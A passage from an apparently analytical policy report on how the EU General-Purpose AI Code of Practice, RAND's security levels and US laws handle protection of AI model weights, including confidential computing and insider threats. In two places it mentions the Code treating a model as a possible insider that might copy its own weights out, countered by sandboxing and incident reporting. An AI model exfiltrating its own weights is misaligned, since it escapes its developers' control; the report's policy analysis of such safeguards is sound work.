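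| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | Non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the provider expects | RAND's report, as an example of relevant guidance | On the list "as appropriate", with substitutes allowed |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) adopted RAND's benchmark, so it asked for the SL3 list of measures. It also required providers to implement every measure on its own list, which included confidential computing. A signatory aiming at SL3 would therefore have had to adopt an SL4 measure early. The drafters didn't explain this. They may have agreed with RAND's advice to start on the technique urgently, or may have compiled the list from several sources.

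The phrase "once available and practical" has the same weakness as RAND's "when available", and "practical" would also let a provider argue that a product on sale was too slow or too expensive.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) replaced the SL3 benchmark with the SL3 goal in response to complaints that the security measures were too prescriptive. A provider would have had to stop the attackers SL3 covers but could have chosen its own tools, and the listed measures became examples. Six months later, Google DeepMind said in its Frontier Safety Framework that it also used RAND's goals and not the benchmarks.

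The second draft of the code only encouraged providers to go beyond SL3 if they expected state-backed theft, but the third required any provider that could reasonably foresee OC4 attackers to implement measures in line with at least the SL4 goal. OC4 operations are routine for the most capable states, so a leading developer would have found it hard to claim that it didn't foresee any. In practice, this requirement might have made SL4 the legal expectation for the largest companies, although none of them claimed to have reached it.

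### The security goal in the final text

The final Code has no such sentence. Each signatory instead writes its own "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and must take into account the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models.

The list does not name states, but a signatory that expects states to attack has to include them. A provider of a model that could help design weapons or automate AI research would find it hard to justify excluding states, since Google and Anthropic have both written that states might want such models.

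RAND's levels also give a rough idea of how often a defence should succeed against the attackers they name. The Code has no equivalent and calls for enough security to keep the systemic risk "acceptable", by criteria the signatory sets. Two signatories could therefore both name foreign intelligence services in their goals, even if one expected to stop nearly every attempt and the other only the careless ones.

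The Code covers insider threats more broadly than some company policies do. Unlike Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, it doesn't exclude sophisticated employees from the threats that defences must address, though it doesn't specify how capable an insider they must stop. Signatories must run background checks on staff and contractors who could get access to the weights, train employees to recognise insider threats, and limit how many people can reach the weights outside hardened interfaces.

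The Code also treats the model itself as a possible insider. Signatories have to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out, for example by running the model in a sandbox.

The final list of measures covers fewer kinds of assets than the drafts did. The second and third drafts covered "associated assets" such as unreleased research ideas, and the third added training data and code. The final appendix mostly refers to unreleased model parameters, or weights.

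### Confidential computing "as appropriate"

The appendix on security pairs each objective with a measure. Six of these pairs protect the weights directly:

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy | A secure internal register of devices and locations |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access management, with alerts |
| Prevent access in transport and at rest | Encryption of at least 256 bits, with keys on a Trusted Platform Module |
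| Prevent access during temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that doesn't keep data when the power goes off |
| Prevent access during use | "Confidential computing as appropriate", in attested, hardware-based TEEs |
| Prevent physical access | Entry to data centres for required staff only, with regular inspections |

A signatory may replace any of the measures, for example because its computers are set up differently, as long as the replacement achieves the same objective. A company that doesn't use confidential computing must still prevent unauthorised access to the weights while the model runs.

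The Code's requirement is stronger than RAND's "when available". If a developer concludes that no suitable TEE is available, that row of RAND's SL4 table requires nothing else, although the developer must still meet the overall SL4 goal. Under the Code, the objective still applies when suitable hardware is lacking. The final text dropped the RAND level, but it is arguably firmer about using confidential computing to protect weights in use than the third draft, which gave the technique as one example among several.

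The words "as appropriate" weaken the rule less than they would in ordinary use, because the Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. The definition includes methods beyond the state of the art. A signatory can't skip confidential computing merely because it is inconvenient, but it can argue that the technique is unsuitable, for instance because its accelerators don't support it, or unnecessary, because other defences already keep intruders off the machine.

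The wording leaves some doubt about what a company has to justify in writing. If it replaces a listed measure, it has to justify the replacement to the AI Office. But a company might argue that confidential computing was never appropriate in its case, so it hasn't deviated from the list. This reading seems weak, since the company would still have to explain how its measures meet its Security Goal, but it could lead to a shorter explanation than the drafters probably wanted.

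### What could count as an equivalent

A signatory that runs its model on ordinary servers, where the operating system can read the decrypted weights in memory, could propose several substitutes.

A limit on outgoing data would be hard to defend as the only substitute. The Code lists output-rate limits separately, to reduce the risk of someone taking the weights out of the system. The objective for weights in use is to prevent access, and an intruder who can read the server's memory has access even if the data leaves too slowly to be useful. The signatory might reasonably argue that a thief who can't remove the weights hasn't achieved anything, but that argument about risk doesn't quite satisfy the wording of the objective.

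Isolation looks more promising. The signatory could keep the servers on a separate network, minimise the software on them, and require two people to approve any administrator's session. These measures would make unauthorised access to the memory unlikely. Whether they are enough depends on the attackers named in the Security Goal. They might be enough if the goal covers only criminal gangs, but not if it includes a state with a supply of undisclosed software flaws, or two colluding administrators who approve each other's sessions.

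The signatory could also use a TEE on the main processor and connect an unprotected accelerator to it, as in one of the designs by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Confidential computing would then cover only part of the workload. The Code calls for hardware-based TEEs that can prove what they are running, but it doesn't specify that the accelerator must have one.

Signatories may also introduce security measures in stages as their models become more capable. A company could promise confidential computing for its next generation of models and use isolation until then. This fits the slow pace of hardware development, though the Code sets no deadline for the later stage.

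### The Code's TEE and RAND's conditions

RAND attaches three conditions to confidential computing at SL4, and the Code includes none of them in its entry on the technique.

The Code relies on restricted entry and inspections of the building, and doesn't call for protection against physical attacks on the chip. Guards would help against outsiders who try attacks like those of autumn 2025, but less against a technician who is allowed inside.

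The Code differs from RAND on where to keep the key that decrypts the weights. It suggests a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and can refuse to release them if the computer started up with altered software. A TPM protects the data on a stolen disk well, but once it releases a key to the operating system, an intruder who controls that system may be able to get the key and decrypt the weights. A signatory that followed RAND's stricter rule and kept the key only in the TEE would be departing from the Code's list and would have to justify doing so, which should not be difficult.

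The European code of practice doesn't require signatories to have the audited, signed program that RAND wants, but they must check for flaws and leaks in any software interface that can reach the weights. A security team, automated tools or both can do the review, though an automated scan probably wouldn't catch a deliberately hidden leak.

A developer could therefore meet the Code's entry with a TEE that falls short of SL4 on all three conditions. The Code allows this because it only requires measures adequate against the attackers in the signatory's goal. So a report that a company "uses confidential computing" under the Code gives little information about whether the company would satisfy RAND's conditions.

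Signatories also have to give outside evaluators enough access to test a model properly, which can include its internal activity and gradients, as well as a version with the fewest safety measures. RAND's SL4 program returns only the model's response, so it would block much of this testing. The signatory would need a second, more permissive program in a TEE or a separate setup for testing, and either one would give a thief another target. The Code calls for signatories to secure these evaluations but does not specify how.

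Evaluators who test a model after its release may also get access on their own premises, including through a copy transported there. A TEE could help most here, because the signatory doesn't control the building. An encrypted copy that only an approved machine can open would let the evaluator run the model without holding readable weights. RAND's physical condition would matter a great deal, as at any outside site.

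### What a signatory has to tell the AI Office

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it sends the AI Office a Model Report. Samwald and colleagues require the security part of the report to contain:

- the Security Goal;
- all the security measures in place;
- an explanation of how the measures meet the goal, including how far they follow international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report";
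- a justification for every substitute.

The mention of RAND is therefore a suggestion about what evidence a signatory could use to explain its security. A signatory could refer to SL3 or SL4, or it could use another standard. If it uses RAND's scale, it can choose between the goals and the benchmarks, and it doesn't have to say which it chose. An AI Office official comparing two reports that both refer to "SL3" would need to check whether each used the goals or the benchmarks.

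If the company expects to develop the current model further over the next six months, the report also has to describe any new security measures it plans for future models. This could give the AI Office advance notice of plans for confidential computing. A signatory normally has to send an updated report on its most capable model on the market at least every six months, and would have to describe any security changes in it.

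The final text gives outside reviewers a smaller role than the earlier drafts did. The second draft called for frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. The final text makes independent validation an objective "if internal expertise is inadequate", and signatories judge their own expertise. They must also test their defences with simulated attacks, as appropriate to the risk.

The AI Office receives the full report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public may see only a summary, which companies publish where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can remove details from the summary that would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a list of defences is useful to a thief. But naming the general technique would probably do little harm, and the Code doesn't require it. People outside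 the AI Office may therefore never learn which signatories run their models in TEEs and which rely on a substitute.

A signatory must send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out of the company's systems, within five days of learning that the model was involved. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The initial report could help the authorities warn likely targets, although a thief may already be using the weights by then. Because the five days start only when the company learns of the model's involvement, a company with poor monitoring may never have anything to report.

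### United States policy

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for data centres for military and intelligence AI that can withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This description roughly matches OC5, RAND's top class of attackers. The plan assigns the writing of technical standards for these data centres to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It does not mention RAND's security levels or confidential computing.

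These standards would protect the government's sensitive work. A developer that serves the public from ordinary data centres would not have to follow them, but might have to if it placed a copy of its model in a government facility. The plan is much vaguer about private companies, recommending that agencies work with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders.

The Commerce Department had tried a different approach in January 2025, when its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion extended export controls to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to many countries. Like the EU's Code, the framework left out closed models that were weaker than the best open ones. Export controls govern legal transfers, so a licence requirement does not prevent theft. In May 2025,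 days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2025, would require the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write a "playbook" on protecting advanced AI, including the weights, from theft. The center would also have to identify any levels of security that would need substantial government involvement. The bill doesn't number these levels or refer to RAND's, but RAND raised the same question about SL5. The bill doesn't mention confidential computing, though the agency could include it in the playbook.

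State law requires less detail. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed the 10²⁶ threshold. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law does not specify a RAND level or technique, so developers choose their own measures.

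New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version called for reasonable technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors", but did not define that term or mention RAND's security levels. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The California law requires every large developer to publish its framework, although developers can redact parts for security. The EU's Code doesn't guarantee publication, but it gives the regulator more information, since a signatory has to account for each security measure it replaces. A Californian developer can comply with the state law by describing its encryption and access controls in general terms. If it has also signed the Code, it has to tell the AI Office how it protects the weights while the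 model is running.
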